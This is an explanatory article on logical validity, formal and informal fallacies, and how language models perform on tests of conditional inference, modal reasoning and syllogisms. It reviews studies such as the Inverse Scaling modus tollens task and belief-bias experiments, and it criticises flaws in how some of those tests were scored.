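# Logical fallacies, red herrings and invalid inferences in language models: what formal error tests show

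## Validity, fallacies and the question of rules or patterns

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. People use these programs to answer questions, write software and check arguments, but the programs make logical errors. A model may accept an argument whose conclusion does not follow from its premises, or reject one whose conclusion does. It may also solve a problem, then fail it when someone adds an irrelevant sentence. Logicians have names for many such errors and exact methods for exposing them, so researchers can write test questions with objectively correct answers.

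These errors are harder to interpret. A model that accepts a bad argument may never have learned the rule that the argument breaks, in which case its correct answers elsewhere come from resemblance to text in its training data. Or it may have learned the rule and failed to apply it. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) note in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey of such errors, that researchers still disagree about whether models reason in anything like the way humans do.

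### Valid and invalid arguments

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if all its premises are true, whatever its topic-specific words mean. Logical words such as "if", "not", "and", "all" and "some" keep their meanings. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) illustrates this with two inferences from "Ann is to the left of Bob". We can infer that Bob is to the right of Ann, but this inference is not valid in the logician's strict sense because it depends on the meanings of "left" and "right". The inference to "someone is to the left of Bob" is valid because it still holds when any other relation replaces "to the left of".

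A valid argument doesn't need true premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example of a valid argument: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. Logicians call a valid argument "sound" only if its premises are also true.

A true conclusion doesn't show that an argument is valid either. Suppose someone had argued, while John Paul II was alive, that all popes live at the Vatican, that John Paul II lives at the Vatican, and that he is therefore a pope. The premises and conclusion were all true. But the same form can be used to argue that all basketballs are round, that the Earth is round, and that the Earth is therefore a basketball. This is a counterexample, an argument of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion, and one counterexample is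 enough to show that a form is invalid.

Tests of language models often use four argument forms built on "if". In "if p then q", p is the antecedent and q the consequent.

- **Modus ponens** (valid): if p then q; p; therefore q. If she is Brazilian, she speaks Portuguese; she is Brazilian; so she speaks Portuguese. A counterexample would need a Brazilian woman who speaks no Portuguese, and the first premise excludes her.
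- **Modus tollens** (valid): if p then q; not q; therefore not p. She speaks no Portuguese, so she is not Brazilian. A counterexample would need the same impossible woman.
- **Affirming the consequent** (invalid): if p then q; q; therefore p. She speaks Portuguese, so she is Brazilian. She may come from Lisbon.
- **Denying the antecedent** (invalid): if p then q; not p; therefore not q. If Mary was at the wedding, Sue was at the wedding; Mary was not there; so Sue was not there. Sue may have had her own invitation and gone alone.

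The Portuguese example comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, which adds that people often mistake affirming the consequent for modus ponens. The two look alike because both start with the same conditional and then assert half of it, the "if" part in modus ponens and the "then" part in affirming the consequent.

In classical logic, one truth table is enough to check all four forms. It lists every combination of true and false for p and q, and the value of "if p then q" for each.

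| p | q | if p then q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

A form is valid if its conclusion is true in every row where all its premises are true. Modus ponens leaves only the first row, where q is true. Modus tollens leaves only the last, where p is false. Affirming the consequent leaves the first and third rows, and it fails because p is false in the third, as with the woman from Lisbon. Denying the antecedent leaves the third and fourth rows, and it fails because q is true in the third even though p is false, as when Sue is at the wedding without Mary.

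The truth table simplifies English. It makes "if p then q" true whenever p is false, and Holliday and colleagues point out that almost no philosopher or linguist now accepts this as the meaning of the ordinary word. For example, the chance that a fair coin lands heads if flipped is one half, and learning that nobody is likely to flip it does not raise that chance, although the table implies that it should. This objection does not affect the verdicts on the four forms above, which are uncontroversial. The table's verdicts on other inferences with "if" are less certain, so a test that grades every answer by it can mark a model wrong for reasoning correctly.

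### Syllogisms

A syllogism is an argument about classes with two premises and a conclusion. Each of these three sentences can be one of four types: "all A are B", "no A are B", "some A are B" or "some A are not B". That makes 64 combinations, and the term the premises share can be placed in four ways, so there are 256 possible forms. Only 24 are valid, and nine of those need the assumption that some class in the argument has members. Logicians call this the problem of existential import. Whether "all unicorns are white" implies that unicorns exist is a matter of convention, so a test-writer has to choose.

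A Venn diagram is a quick way to check whether a syllogism is valid, and Lander University's *Venn Diagrams*, a page from a logic course, recommends it for that reason. The diagram has three overlapping circles, one for each class. Shading marks a region as empty, and a cross marks a region that has something in it. "All A are B" is drawn by shading the part of A outside B, "no B are C" by shading the overlap of B and C, and a "some" sentence by putting a cross in a region. If the premises are "all A are B" and "no B are C", the first shades the part of the A and C overlap that lies outside B, and the second shades the part inside B. The whole overlap is then shaded, which is how "no A are C" is drawn, so the form is valid.

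The course text *Philosophy 112* has a less obvious case: some ducks are birds, no birds are mammals, therefore no ducks are mammals. All three sentences are true, but the argument is invalid. In the diagram, the part of "ducks" that lies inside "mammals" and outside "birds" stays unshaded, so the premises don't rule out a duck that is a mammal. Replacing "ducks" with "pets" shows the problem, because some pets are birds and no birds are mammals, yet pet dogs are mammals. Arguments like the one about ducks are useful to experimenters because a reader who checks only whether the conclusion is true will accept them.

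### Formal fallacies, informal fallacies and red herrings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* starts from a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it is. A formal fallacy is an argument whose form is invalid. LibreTexts' *Formal vs. Informal Fallacies* illustrates this with words from Lewis Carroll: if toves are brillig, then toves are slithy; toves are slithy; therefore toves are brillig. Anyone who knows the forms can see that this argument affirms the consequent, even without knowing what a tove is.

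Informal fallacies fail through content, relevance or wording and not through form alone, so detecting them requires understanding the argument. Equivocation uses one phrase in two senses, as in "The end of life is death; happiness is the end of life; therefore death is happiness." Begging the question assumes in a premise what the argument sets out to prove. Such an argument is usually valid, because a statement follows from itself, so a valid argument can still be a bad one. The literature does not always separate formal from informal fallacies cleanly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats affirming the consequent as a formal fallacy and also lists it among the fallacies of relevance.

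"Red herring" has two senses, both referring to irrelevant material that looks relevant and draws a reasoner off the question. In the study of argument, it names a move that one speaker makes against another. Walton (2004), in *Classification of Fallacies of Relevance*, discusses a textbook example in which someone answers a call to remove pesticides from fruit and vegetables by praising the vitamins in carrots and oranges. In another, a speaker responds to a professor's complaint about campus parking with gossip about the professor's love affair. Walton distinguishes a red herring from an argument that simply proves the wrong conclusion, because the red herring looks like a deliberate attempt to lead the listener elsewhere, perhaps to no conclusion at all.

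"Red herring" has another sense in testing. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, defines it as an irrelevant passage added to a problem. The experimenter adds the passage without changing the correct answer, then checks whether the model still finds that answer. Spotting a diversion in someone else's argument and solving a problem despite an irrelevant passage are different abilities, and a model could have either without the other.

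### Three hypotheses

The experiments use models at different stages of training. A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests and answer correctly. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) explains that reasoning models typically learn to do this by imitating worked examples and then by earning rewards for answers that a computer can check.

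The *rules hypothesis* holds that models apply rules of inference. Applying a rule here means judging an argument by its form alone, so that the judgement stays the same when the topic, premise order or irrelevant material changes. This definition places few limits on how a model reaches its judgement. A program that tested each argument by searching for a counterexample would count as applying a rule even if it stored nothing resembling "modus ponens". Johnson-Laird's *Deductive Reasoning* (1999) describes a similar dispute about people, in which rival theories explain reasoning by factual knowledge, formal rules or mental models (imagined situations in which the premises hold). A model need not reason as people do to apply a rule. Millière and Rathkopf observe that a network with a strange but general method of addition can add, whereas one with a giant table of memorised sums cannot, because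 it fails on any sum missing from the table.

According to the *pattern hypothesis*, models judge by surface features that went with the right answer in their training text. Such shortcuts are well known in machine learning. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that classified photographs of skin cancers successfully, but partly by checking for a ruler in the picture, since photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Another system did well on a test of inference because certain keywords happened to go with certain answers. In a logic test, the cue might be a believable conclusion, a stock phrase, or the word "not" in the right place. The hypothesis is hard to state precisely because patterns can be more or less abstract. A system that responded to the pattern "conditional, then its antecedent, then its consequent" under every topic and wording would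 be applying modus ponens.

According to the *unreliable-rules hypothesis*, models have learned rules but do not apply them dependably. The hypothesis predicts errors, sometimes many, that are not caused by ignorance of the rule. It relies on the distinction between competence and performance, which linguists and psychologists have used since Noam Chomsky drew it in 1965.

### Competence and performance

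Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student who knows the material can fail. Researchers readily grant that a language model may perform well without competence but, Millière and Rathkopf argue, have been slower to consider that a competent model may perform badly.

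A model can have a capacity and still fail to show it in its answers, for example because of the form of the question. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank in which asking models directly which of two sentences was better English often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities the models assigned to sentences such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The direct question also tested the ability to report on grammar. This problem affects base models most. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a base model that could not answer a psychological test in the required format but showed the relevant competence in the probabilities it gave to different completions.

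A model may also fail because it has too little computation. When it must answer at once, it can do only a fixed amount of work, and it may get the same problem right if it has room to write out steps. A third possible cause is interference from memorised answers. Small networks trained on modular addition (adding and keeping the remainder, as on a clock face) can learn a fully general method and still give wrong answers for a time because answers memorised earlier in training interfere with it. These networks contain both a rule and a store of remembered cases, so they don't fit cleanly into either the rules hypothesis or the pattern hypothesis.

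A single result can support two hypotheses, as one published exchange shows. Webb and colleagues had found that language models matched people on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell repeated the puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, found that accuracy fell, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires a model to count positions in a list, which models did badly without a tool, and they attributed the errors to counting rather than to analogy.

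An explanation of this kind is always available, and if every error can be attributed to performance, the unreliable-rules hypothesis can never be refuted. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives a reasonable condition: a failure shows that a capacity is missing only if no equally good explanation is compatible with having it. An equally good explanation must be more than conceivable. Anyone who attributes an error to counting, length or format should be able to show that it disappears when that obstacle is removed. If a model still affirms the consequent in a short, plain question with ample room to work, few explanations remain other than a fault in the rule itself.

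The same standard should apply to people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to discount human mistakes as slips while expecting near-perfect scores from a network before crediting it with any competence. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) had already raised the general problem of how to distinguish deep differences between minds and machines from superficial ones.

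### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses give different forecasts when an experimenter changes one thing and leaves the logic alone.

| Change to the test | Rules | Patterns | Unreliable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic is new, the form the same | Verdicts stay the same | Verdicts shift with the topic; errors gather where a familiar cue disagrees with the form | Some errors, which shrink with more room to work |
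| The question contains irrelevant material | No effect | Errors rise most when the material resembles what usually matters in such problems | Errors rise with the load on the model and fall when it has more computation |
| The rule itself is new | The model follows it in fresh cases once it has learned it | The model falls back on the nearest familiar rule, or succeeds only on cases close to its examples | The model follows it in short cases and slips in long ones |
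| A faulty step from a longer argument appears again, alone | Few faulty steps to begin with | The model makes the same error, because the cue is still there | The model usually gets the step right |

Some of these cells are better supported than others. A model might apply the rules it has but be poor at learning new ones, so failure with an invented rule is stronger evidence against general rule-learning than against a grasp of modus ponens. The last row is also open to doubt, because a step taken out of a long proof may look more like a textbook exercise than it did in the proof, which would help a pattern-matcher too. The topic row is the hardest to dispute when the errors line up with a cue, but someone who thinks the model applies rules unreliably could still say that the cue interfered with a rule it has.

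Researchers have made each of these changes in tests that use single inferences, syllogisms with altered content, planted red herrings and line-by-line proof checking. Others have compared models' mistakes with people's, asked models to name fallacies, controlled models' training data, or examined their internal workings.

### Why an accuracy score cannot choose

In a hypothetical test of 100 arguments, half are valid. In 80 of the arguments, the conclusion is believable if the argument is valid and unbelievable if it is invalid. In the other 20, believability and validity conflict. A model that ignores logic and accepts any conclusion that sounds true scores 80. A model that checks the form of every argument but errs at random on one in five also scores 80 on average. The only way to tell them apart is to look at which arguments each gets wrong, since the first model gets all 20 conflicting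 cases wrong and the second gets about 16 of them right.

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) argue that a single accuracy figure on a benchmark combines language understanding, memorisation, shortcuts and reasoning. They cite a finding by Chung and colleagues that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, scored higher on two standard tests of logical reasoning when prompted to avoid reasoning logically.

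Their remedy is to give a model the same problem in two wordings and count how often it gets both right. A list of sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" places between 4 and 1,024 people in a line, and the model must say which of the two people at the ends is in front. The second version turns some sentences round ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles the list. This is not pure logic in the strict sense above, since it depends on what "behind" means, but the rule is the same at every length. With 1,024 people, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 77.5 per cent of the original versions correctly but got both versions right in only 56.8 per cent of pairs. Across all lengths, the smaller GPT-5-mini scored 70 per cent on one wording and 72 on the other, yet it got exactly one version right in about a third of pairs. The two scores were close because it failed only the first version about as often as it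 failed only the second.

Random errors could explain those split pairs, so they do not yet support the pattern hypothesis. A model making random errors at GPT-4.1's rate would split nearly 40 per cent of its pairs, and GPT-4.1 split 33 per cent. A control that Jiang and Zhai added provides better evidence. Shuffling the sentences changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points, while fully rewriting them with "behind" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9 points and GPT-5's by a further 11. Random errors would be equally likely with either wording, so either the models rely partly on familiar phrasing, or they sometimes fail at the extra step of reversing a sentence.

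High scores also need careful interpretation. With reasoning set to high effort, the later GPT-5.4 answered more than 99 per cent of questions correctly on both wordings with up to 1,024 people. In a separate set with 2,048 people, it scored 94 per cent on the original wording and 65 per cent on the other, but that set also presented the problems differently, so length may not be the cause of the drop. Nor does a correct answer show that a model worked through the line of people, because the question is always about the two ends and a single sentence mentioning one of them is enough to answer it. Jiang and Zhai therefore claim only that a finite set of questions can reveal a model breaking a rule but cannot prove that it will always follow it.

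## Tests of single inferences with "if", "or", "must" and "might"

The simplest way to test a model's logic is to fill one argument form with many contents and count how often the model accepts the conclusion. Holliday and colleagues used this method. Their first modus tollens question gives the premises "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was at the wedding" and "Sue was not at the wedding", and asks whether we can infer that Mary was not there. They had a language model write 19 more questions of the same form, then put all 20 to each of 25 other models and told them to answer only "yes" or "no".

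Each question also came in a version with nonsense words ("If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled"), a version with the premises in the opposite order, and a version with both changes. The nonsense words guard against belief bias, because a sentence made of them is neither plausible nor implausible. They made less difference than one might expect. How often a model said "yes" to a form with real words correlated strongly with how often it said "yes" with nonsense words (0.85), so the topic alone cannot explain most of the wrong answers.

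Replacing "infer" with "deduce" or "logically conclude" also changed little. Asking whether the form of argument was "logically valid" made some models accept fewer fallacies, but some also accepted fewer valid arguments, so part of the gain came from answering "no" more often.

A test therefore needs both valid and invalid forms. A model that answers "yes" to everything scores 100 per cent on modus ponens and modus tollens, the same as a perfect logician, but zero on affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent. Including both kinds of form is especially important when testing base models, which may complete valid and invalid prompts in the same way. The basic set that Holliday and colleagues used has 12 valid and 12 invalid kinds of question, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50 per cent.

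### How people answer

People make many mistakes on the four conditional forms. The table shows the percentage who accepted each conclusion in three sets of results. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* gives approximate figures from earlier research on abstract conditionals, such as those about letters and numbers on cards. *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* used two abstract questions per form. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (Wang and Shi, 2025) collected 710 responses to questions about everyday activities, including some questions about what is possible or certain.

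| Source | Modus ponens (valid) | Modus tollens (valid) | Affirming the consequent (invalid) | Denying the antecedent (invalid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* | 100 | 60 | 75 | 55 |
| *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* | 94 | 59 | 82 | 44 |
| Wang and Shi | 90 | 63 | 78 | 59 |

In all three, more people accepted affirming the consequent, which is a fallacy, than modus tollens, which is valid. People often read "if" as "if and only if", which makes all four forms valid. This may partly explain the result, but it can't fully explain it, because people who read "if" that way should accept modus tollens as readily as the other forms.

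*Causal conditionals and counterfactuals* describes a theory of why modus tollens is difficult. Someone who hears "if there is a triangle, then there is a circle" first imagines a single situation containing both shapes. Modus ponens fits that situation, but modus tollens requires imagining others. The theory would also explain why affirming the consequent is tempting, since a circle fits the imagined situation too. Psychologists have rival theories of how people understand conditionals and do not agree on which is right.

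### The modus tollens task that larger models failed

Language models usually improve as they get bigger and train on more text. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find exceptions. It drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, one of them to Sicong Huang and Daniel Wurgaft for a set of 1,236 modus tollens questions. In one question, the premises are that if John has a pet, then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. The model must judge whether the conclusion that John doesn't have a pet is correct, and the right answer is "Yes".

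In every model family the contest tested, the small models scored near 100 per cent and the large ones near zero. McKenzie and colleagues suggested that the large models were imitating people. Humans often get modus tollens wrong, so the training text probably contains many examples of the mistake, and larger models are better at reproducing their training text.

There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. Crowd workers who checked a sample of the questions, and were allowed to use the internet, agreed with the official answer 98.8 per cent of the time, so these questions did not mislead people much. The more serious problem, which McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, is that the right answer to every question was "Yes". A small model that always answered "Yes" would score 100 per cent without any logic, and a larger model that always answered "No" would score zero. The decline may therefore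 show a shift from favouring "Yes" to favouring "No". Including questions that affirm the consequent, where the right answer is "No", would have revealed this, because the small models would have failed them.

The trend also reversed. McKenzie and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, had already run the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest of these used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, accuracy fell with size and then rose again. They also added a solved example to the prompt, either with the answer alone or with the reasoning written out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on modus tollens, with model size in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

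| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 100 | 0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| One example, answer only | 100 | 0 | 12.5 | 78.4 |
| The same example with its reasoning | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.99 |

Scores on modus tollens followed a U shape as model size increased, but the largest model scored below the smallest. An example without reasoning didn't help the 8-billion-parameter model and hurt the 62-billion-parameter one. When Wei and colleagues instead drew the example at random from the contest's own questions, where the answer is always "Yes", the largest model's score fell to 50.5 per cent.

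Wei and colleagues speculate that the U shape arises because small models can do neither the real task nor an easier task that resembles it, medium-sized models do the easier task by mistake, and large models do the real one. If so, small models should score around 50 per cent, but the smallest PaLM model scored 100 per cent, which a fixed preference for "Yes" would explain better.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that these models could do more than their first answers suggested. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from zero to 99.4 per cent when it saw one example with reasoning and wrote out its own, as the unreliable-rules hypothesis predicts. But the right answer was still always "Yes", and a model could reach it by copying the example's layout. The set had no invalid arguments, so it is unclear whether the same prompt would also have led the model to accept fallacies.

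The original decline also did not appear in every family of models. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) ran the task on eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. They found no clear trend with either model size or amount of training.

### Results on balanced questions

In the test by Holliday and colleagues, the right answer varies between questions, so a model can't score well by always giving the same one. On the basic set, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 scored 98.5 per cent when it had to answer immediately. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 82.9 per cent and Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 77.1 per cent. The three Llama 2 chat models all scored about 55 per cent, little better than a model that always says "yes" would score.

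The basic set includes inferences with "or" as well as "if". For example, "Fido is inside" follows from "Fido is inside or Fido is in the garden" and "Fido is not in the garden". The set also includes two fallacies with only one premise. One is inferring "if Sue was at the wedding, Mary was" from "if Mary was at the wedding, Sue was".

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised Llama 3 70B's score to about 90 per cent and that of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, from 87.9 to 97.5 per cent. Solved examples made no significant difference, but they used "and" and "or", so they gave no direct help with conditionals. The gains from step-by-step reasoning suggest that the stronger models had learned more than their immediate answers showed. Llama 2 Chat 7B gained only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that it had learned a rule it failed to apply when answering immediately.

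### An inconsistency with "must" and "might"

In most of these tests, the experimenter decides which answers are correct. Holliday and colleagues also found that the models contradicted themselves, which is a problem regardless of which forms of inference one accepts as valid.

Suppose you know that Fido is either inside or in the garden, but not which. It seems true to say "Either Fido is inside or Fido must be in the garden", since the garden is the only other place he could be. It also seems true to say "It's not the case that Fido must be in the garden", because he might be inside. Yet you can't conclude that he is inside. The argument looks like the valid one about "or" above, but adding "must" to the second half of the "or" sentence appears to make it invalid.

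Three questions then expose the contradiction:

1. Given "Fido is inside or must be in the garden" and "it's not the case that he must be in the garden", does it follow that he is inside?
2. Given that Fido might not be in the garden, does it follow that it's not the case that he must be in the garden?
3. Given "Fido is inside or must be in the garden" and "he might not be in the garden", does it follow that he is inside?

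Anyone who says "yes" to the first two questions must also say "yes" to the third, because the second allows "might not" to be replaced with "not must", and the first then gives the conclusion. Even the GPT-4 models answered "yes", "yes" and "no", both with and without written reasoning. They were still often inconsistent when all three questions appeared in the same conversation, and their answers changed with the order of the questions.

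Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralise. The first question has the form "A or B; not B; therefore A", which is valid in simple cases, whereas the third expresses the "not B" less directly, using the word "might". Many models made the corresponding mistake with modus tollens. This is good evidence that the wording of an argument affected their answers when its logic did not. A model could still have learned the simple rule for "or" correctly and then applied it too widely. Holliday and colleagues took the human judgements from the work of philosophers and linguists, so these judgements do not show how often ordinary people would contradict themselves in the same way.

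### Logical form against the probability of the text

According to a simple version of the pattern hypothesis, models do well on text that resembles what they have read. Wang and Shi tested this by measuring the probability that each model assigned to the questions it answered. They used 24 inference forms, half of them valid, with sentences such as "Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book". Some versions replaced plain statements with statements about what is possible or certain. They filled each form with 1,000 different contents, for a total of 24,000 questions.

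For most models, Wang and Shi used the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, rather than a written answer. The score was the right answer's share of the two probabilities combined. Models did better on more probable questions, but the correlation was weak (0.09 in magnitude). Logical form and words such as "certain" also affected the scores after accounting for the probability of the text.

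The ordinary questions did not vary much in probability, which could have weakened the correlation between probability and performance. Wang and Shi therefore made a second set with nonsense words, to which the models assigned much lower probabilities. Probability still did not reliably predict performance, and forms that were hard with ordinary words tended to be hard with nonsense words.

| Score on each form (per cent) | Modus ponens | Modus tollens | Affirming the consequent | Denying the antecedent |
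|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87 | 2 | 65 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77 | 52 | 66 | 79 |
| OpenAI o1 | 100 | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| People | 90 | 63 | 23 | 41 |

A high score on the last two forms means the model rejected the fallacy. Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, did well on denying the antecedent, but this is less impressive because it also rejected nearly every modus tollens argument. The figures for o1, an early reasoning model, come from its written answers to a sample of 2,000 questions, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. All of o1's errors, including those on modus tollens, were on questions about what is certain, and it made none on plain statements or statements about possibility.

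These results are evidence against the idea that familiar wording alone produces correct answers, but models may still rely on more abstract patterns. For example, modus tollens may be rarer than modus ponens in ordinary writing on any subject, and a model that had learned from the frequency of argument forms would then also do worse on modus tollens.

### Converses of scientific claims

Walker, Davidson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing Logical Fallacies In Scientific Reasoning From Large Language Models* that models commit fallacies about science because they affirm statements too readily. They collected 100 accepted claims from medicine and 100 from environmental science. One claim was that smoking implies an increased risk of lung cancer. They made further statements from each claim by reversing its two halves or adding "not", then asked four fairly small models whether each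 statement was correct.

The three stronger models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B) affirmed 94 to 99 per cent of the original claims. They affirmed 41 to 59 per cent of the reversed medical claims and 62 to 71 per cent of the reversed environmental ones. Walker and colleagues count affirming a reversed claim as affirming the consequent.

However, the questions did not ask the models to infer anything. A typical one gives no premise and asks whether "No TBI implies no PTSD" is correct, where TBI is traumatic brain injury and PTSD is post-traumatic stress disorder. A model can answer by recalling whether the two conditions go together. Some reversed claims are also reasonable as statements about the world. For example, one of the original claims is that rising carbon dioxide leads to ocean acidification, and ocean acidification is good grounds to suspect rising carbon dioxide.

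The results suggest that the models were using facts. When Walker and colleagues added "not" to both halves of a claim, the three stronger models affirmed between 41 and 56 per cent of the medical statements but only 4 to 13 per cent of the environmental ones. The logical form was the same, so the subject must have made the difference. These models accepted at most 15 per cent of statements that directly contradicted the original claim, so they were not simply affirming everything.

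Walker and colleagues also mark a model wrong for accepting the contrapositive of a conditional. This is a scoring error, because "if p then q" and its contrapositive, "if not q then not p", are equivalent in classical logic. Their results are better evidence about how small models judge scientific associations than about how those models reason. A test of inference would state the original claim as a premise and ask whether the reversed claim follows from it.

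### Disputes about the meaning of "if"

The contrapositive is hard to test, even for a careful experimenter, because classical logic and ordinary English can differ on whether it is valid. In an example from Holliday and colleagues, the contrapositive of "If it's raining, it's not raining hard" is "If it's raining hard, it's not raining", which is absurd. Classical logic also allows adding a condition to the "if" part, so "if the match is struck, it will light" implies "if the match is struck and has been soaked in water, it will light". Most of the models they tested rejected both forms, as people do, and a truth-table test would have marked them wrong.

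Even modus ponens has a disputed case, which the philosopher Vann McGee published in 1985. In one version, the Lakers, Warriors and Celtics are the only teams left in a tournament. The Lakers are far ahead, and the Celtics have little chance. It is certain that if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. It is also very likely that the Warriors won't win. Modus ponens seems to imply that it is likely that if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. But if the Lakers lost, the Warriors would be the likely winners. The models that did best on the basic set accepted this inference when they had to answer at once, and most still accepted it surprisingly often after reasoning in writing. Whether that is a mistake depends on what "if" means, because the inference is sound if the truth table for "if" is correct.

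The dispute also affects denying the antecedent. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models and 313 people short stories in four languages. In one story, Mary said that Paul would get 50 euros if he mowed the lawn, but nobody mowed it. Asked whether it was true, based on what Mary said, that Paul got the money, people said "no" more than 88 per cent of the time. Strictly, "no" does not follow, because Paul might have earned the money some other way. Morosi and colleagues still count it as the right answer, because such a promise normally suggests that Paul will be paid only if he mows the lawn.

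GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and ten other models closely followed the truth table and so did badly on this test. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 70B, treated "if" as "if and only if". That worked for promises but failed for sentences such as "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", where the pizza doesn't depend on John's hunger. People concluded that the pizza was there in about 57 per cent of such cases. The question about Paul is also ambiguous, since "no" can mean either that he did not get the money or only that Mary's words do not establish that he did.

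*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tests models on cases where textbook logic and everyday judgement disagree. Under the truth table for "if", "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. Reasoning models gave the everyday answer, that this does not follow, 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for non-reasoning models that wrote out their steps. The difference also appears with "might". People usually infer from "It might be raining" that it might not be, but reasoning models almost never did.

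Instructions changed the answers. When told to use strict formal logic, the reasoning models followed it in over 90 per cent of the disputed cases. When told to answer as people naturally would, two of the four gave the everyday answer about three-quarters of the time, and the other two about half the time. Ozeki and colleagues took the everyday answers from the research literature rather than surveying people on the test questions. Still, much of the apparent error here depends on which of the two standards a model applies, and reasoning models tend to apply formal logic.

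### Which errors have gone

Where the two standards agree, the four reasoning models that Ozeki and colleagues tested made no mistakes. They accepted every modus ponens and modus tollens argument and rejected every invalid argument, such as "It must be raining or snowing, so it must be raining". The three non-reasoning models, when they wrote out their steps, accepted at least 99 per cent of the modus ponens and modus tollens arguments but were less reliable on the invalid ones. Llama 3.3 70B failed to reject about a fifth of those. The old failure on modus tollens has therefore gone, at least in short, plain questions.

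Ozeki and colleagues did not test affirming the consequent or denying the antecedent, which are more tempting than the invalid forms they used. But o1 had already rejected both fallacies every time in Wang and Shi's sample. It is therefore hard to argue that reasoning models make elementary errors with "if" because they never learned the rule.

Models' immediate answers are less reliable when the logical rules vary. Logicians have several systems for "must" and "might", which differ over which possible situations count when judging what must be true. "It must be that p, therefore p" is valid if the actual situation always counts, and can fail if it does not. Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, gave models pairs of problems with the same premises and conclusion but different stated rules, chosen so that the correct answers were opposite. When answering directly,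 four of five recent models did worse than a strategy that looked only at the stated rules and ignored the argument. Switching on reasoning mode raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 4.4 to 88.1 per cent on the same prompts. The model could therefore follow the stated rules, but its remaining errors show that it did not always do so, even when it could reason before answering.

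## Same form, different topic: syllogisms and belief bias

Other experiments keep an argument's form fixed and change its topic, whereas Andrieu and Sileo kept the argument fixed and changed the rules. Holliday and colleagues ran a mild version of this test by using nonsense words. A harder version gives a valid argument a conclusion that nobody believes, or an invalid argument a conclusion that everybody knows is true. If models judge arguments by plausibility, their errors should be concentrated in these cases.

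### The four-cell design

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested people with four kinds of syllogism, which were either valid or invalid and had either a believable or an unbelievable conclusion. One set, with the wording slightly simplified, was about cigarettes.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
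| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap; some addictive things are cheap; so some addictive things are not cigarettes | No addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are cheap; so some cigarettes are not addictive |
| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are cheap; so some addictive things are not cigarettes | No cigarettes are cheap; some addictive things are cheap; so some cigarettes are not addictive |

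Each column has a single conclusion, which follows from the premises in the top row but not from those in the bottom row. Comparing the rows therefore shows the effect of logic, and comparing the columns shows the effect of belief. The believable conclusion in the bottom row doesn't follow because its premises allow for every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette.

Some psychologists had explained belief bias as a misreading in which people take "all A are B" to mean "all B are A". To rule out this misreading, Evans and colleagues used only "no" and "some" premises, which mean the same when their terms are swapped.

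Students took part in three experiments, and most read the premises in a passage of about 80 words. The table shows the percentage who accepted each conclusion.

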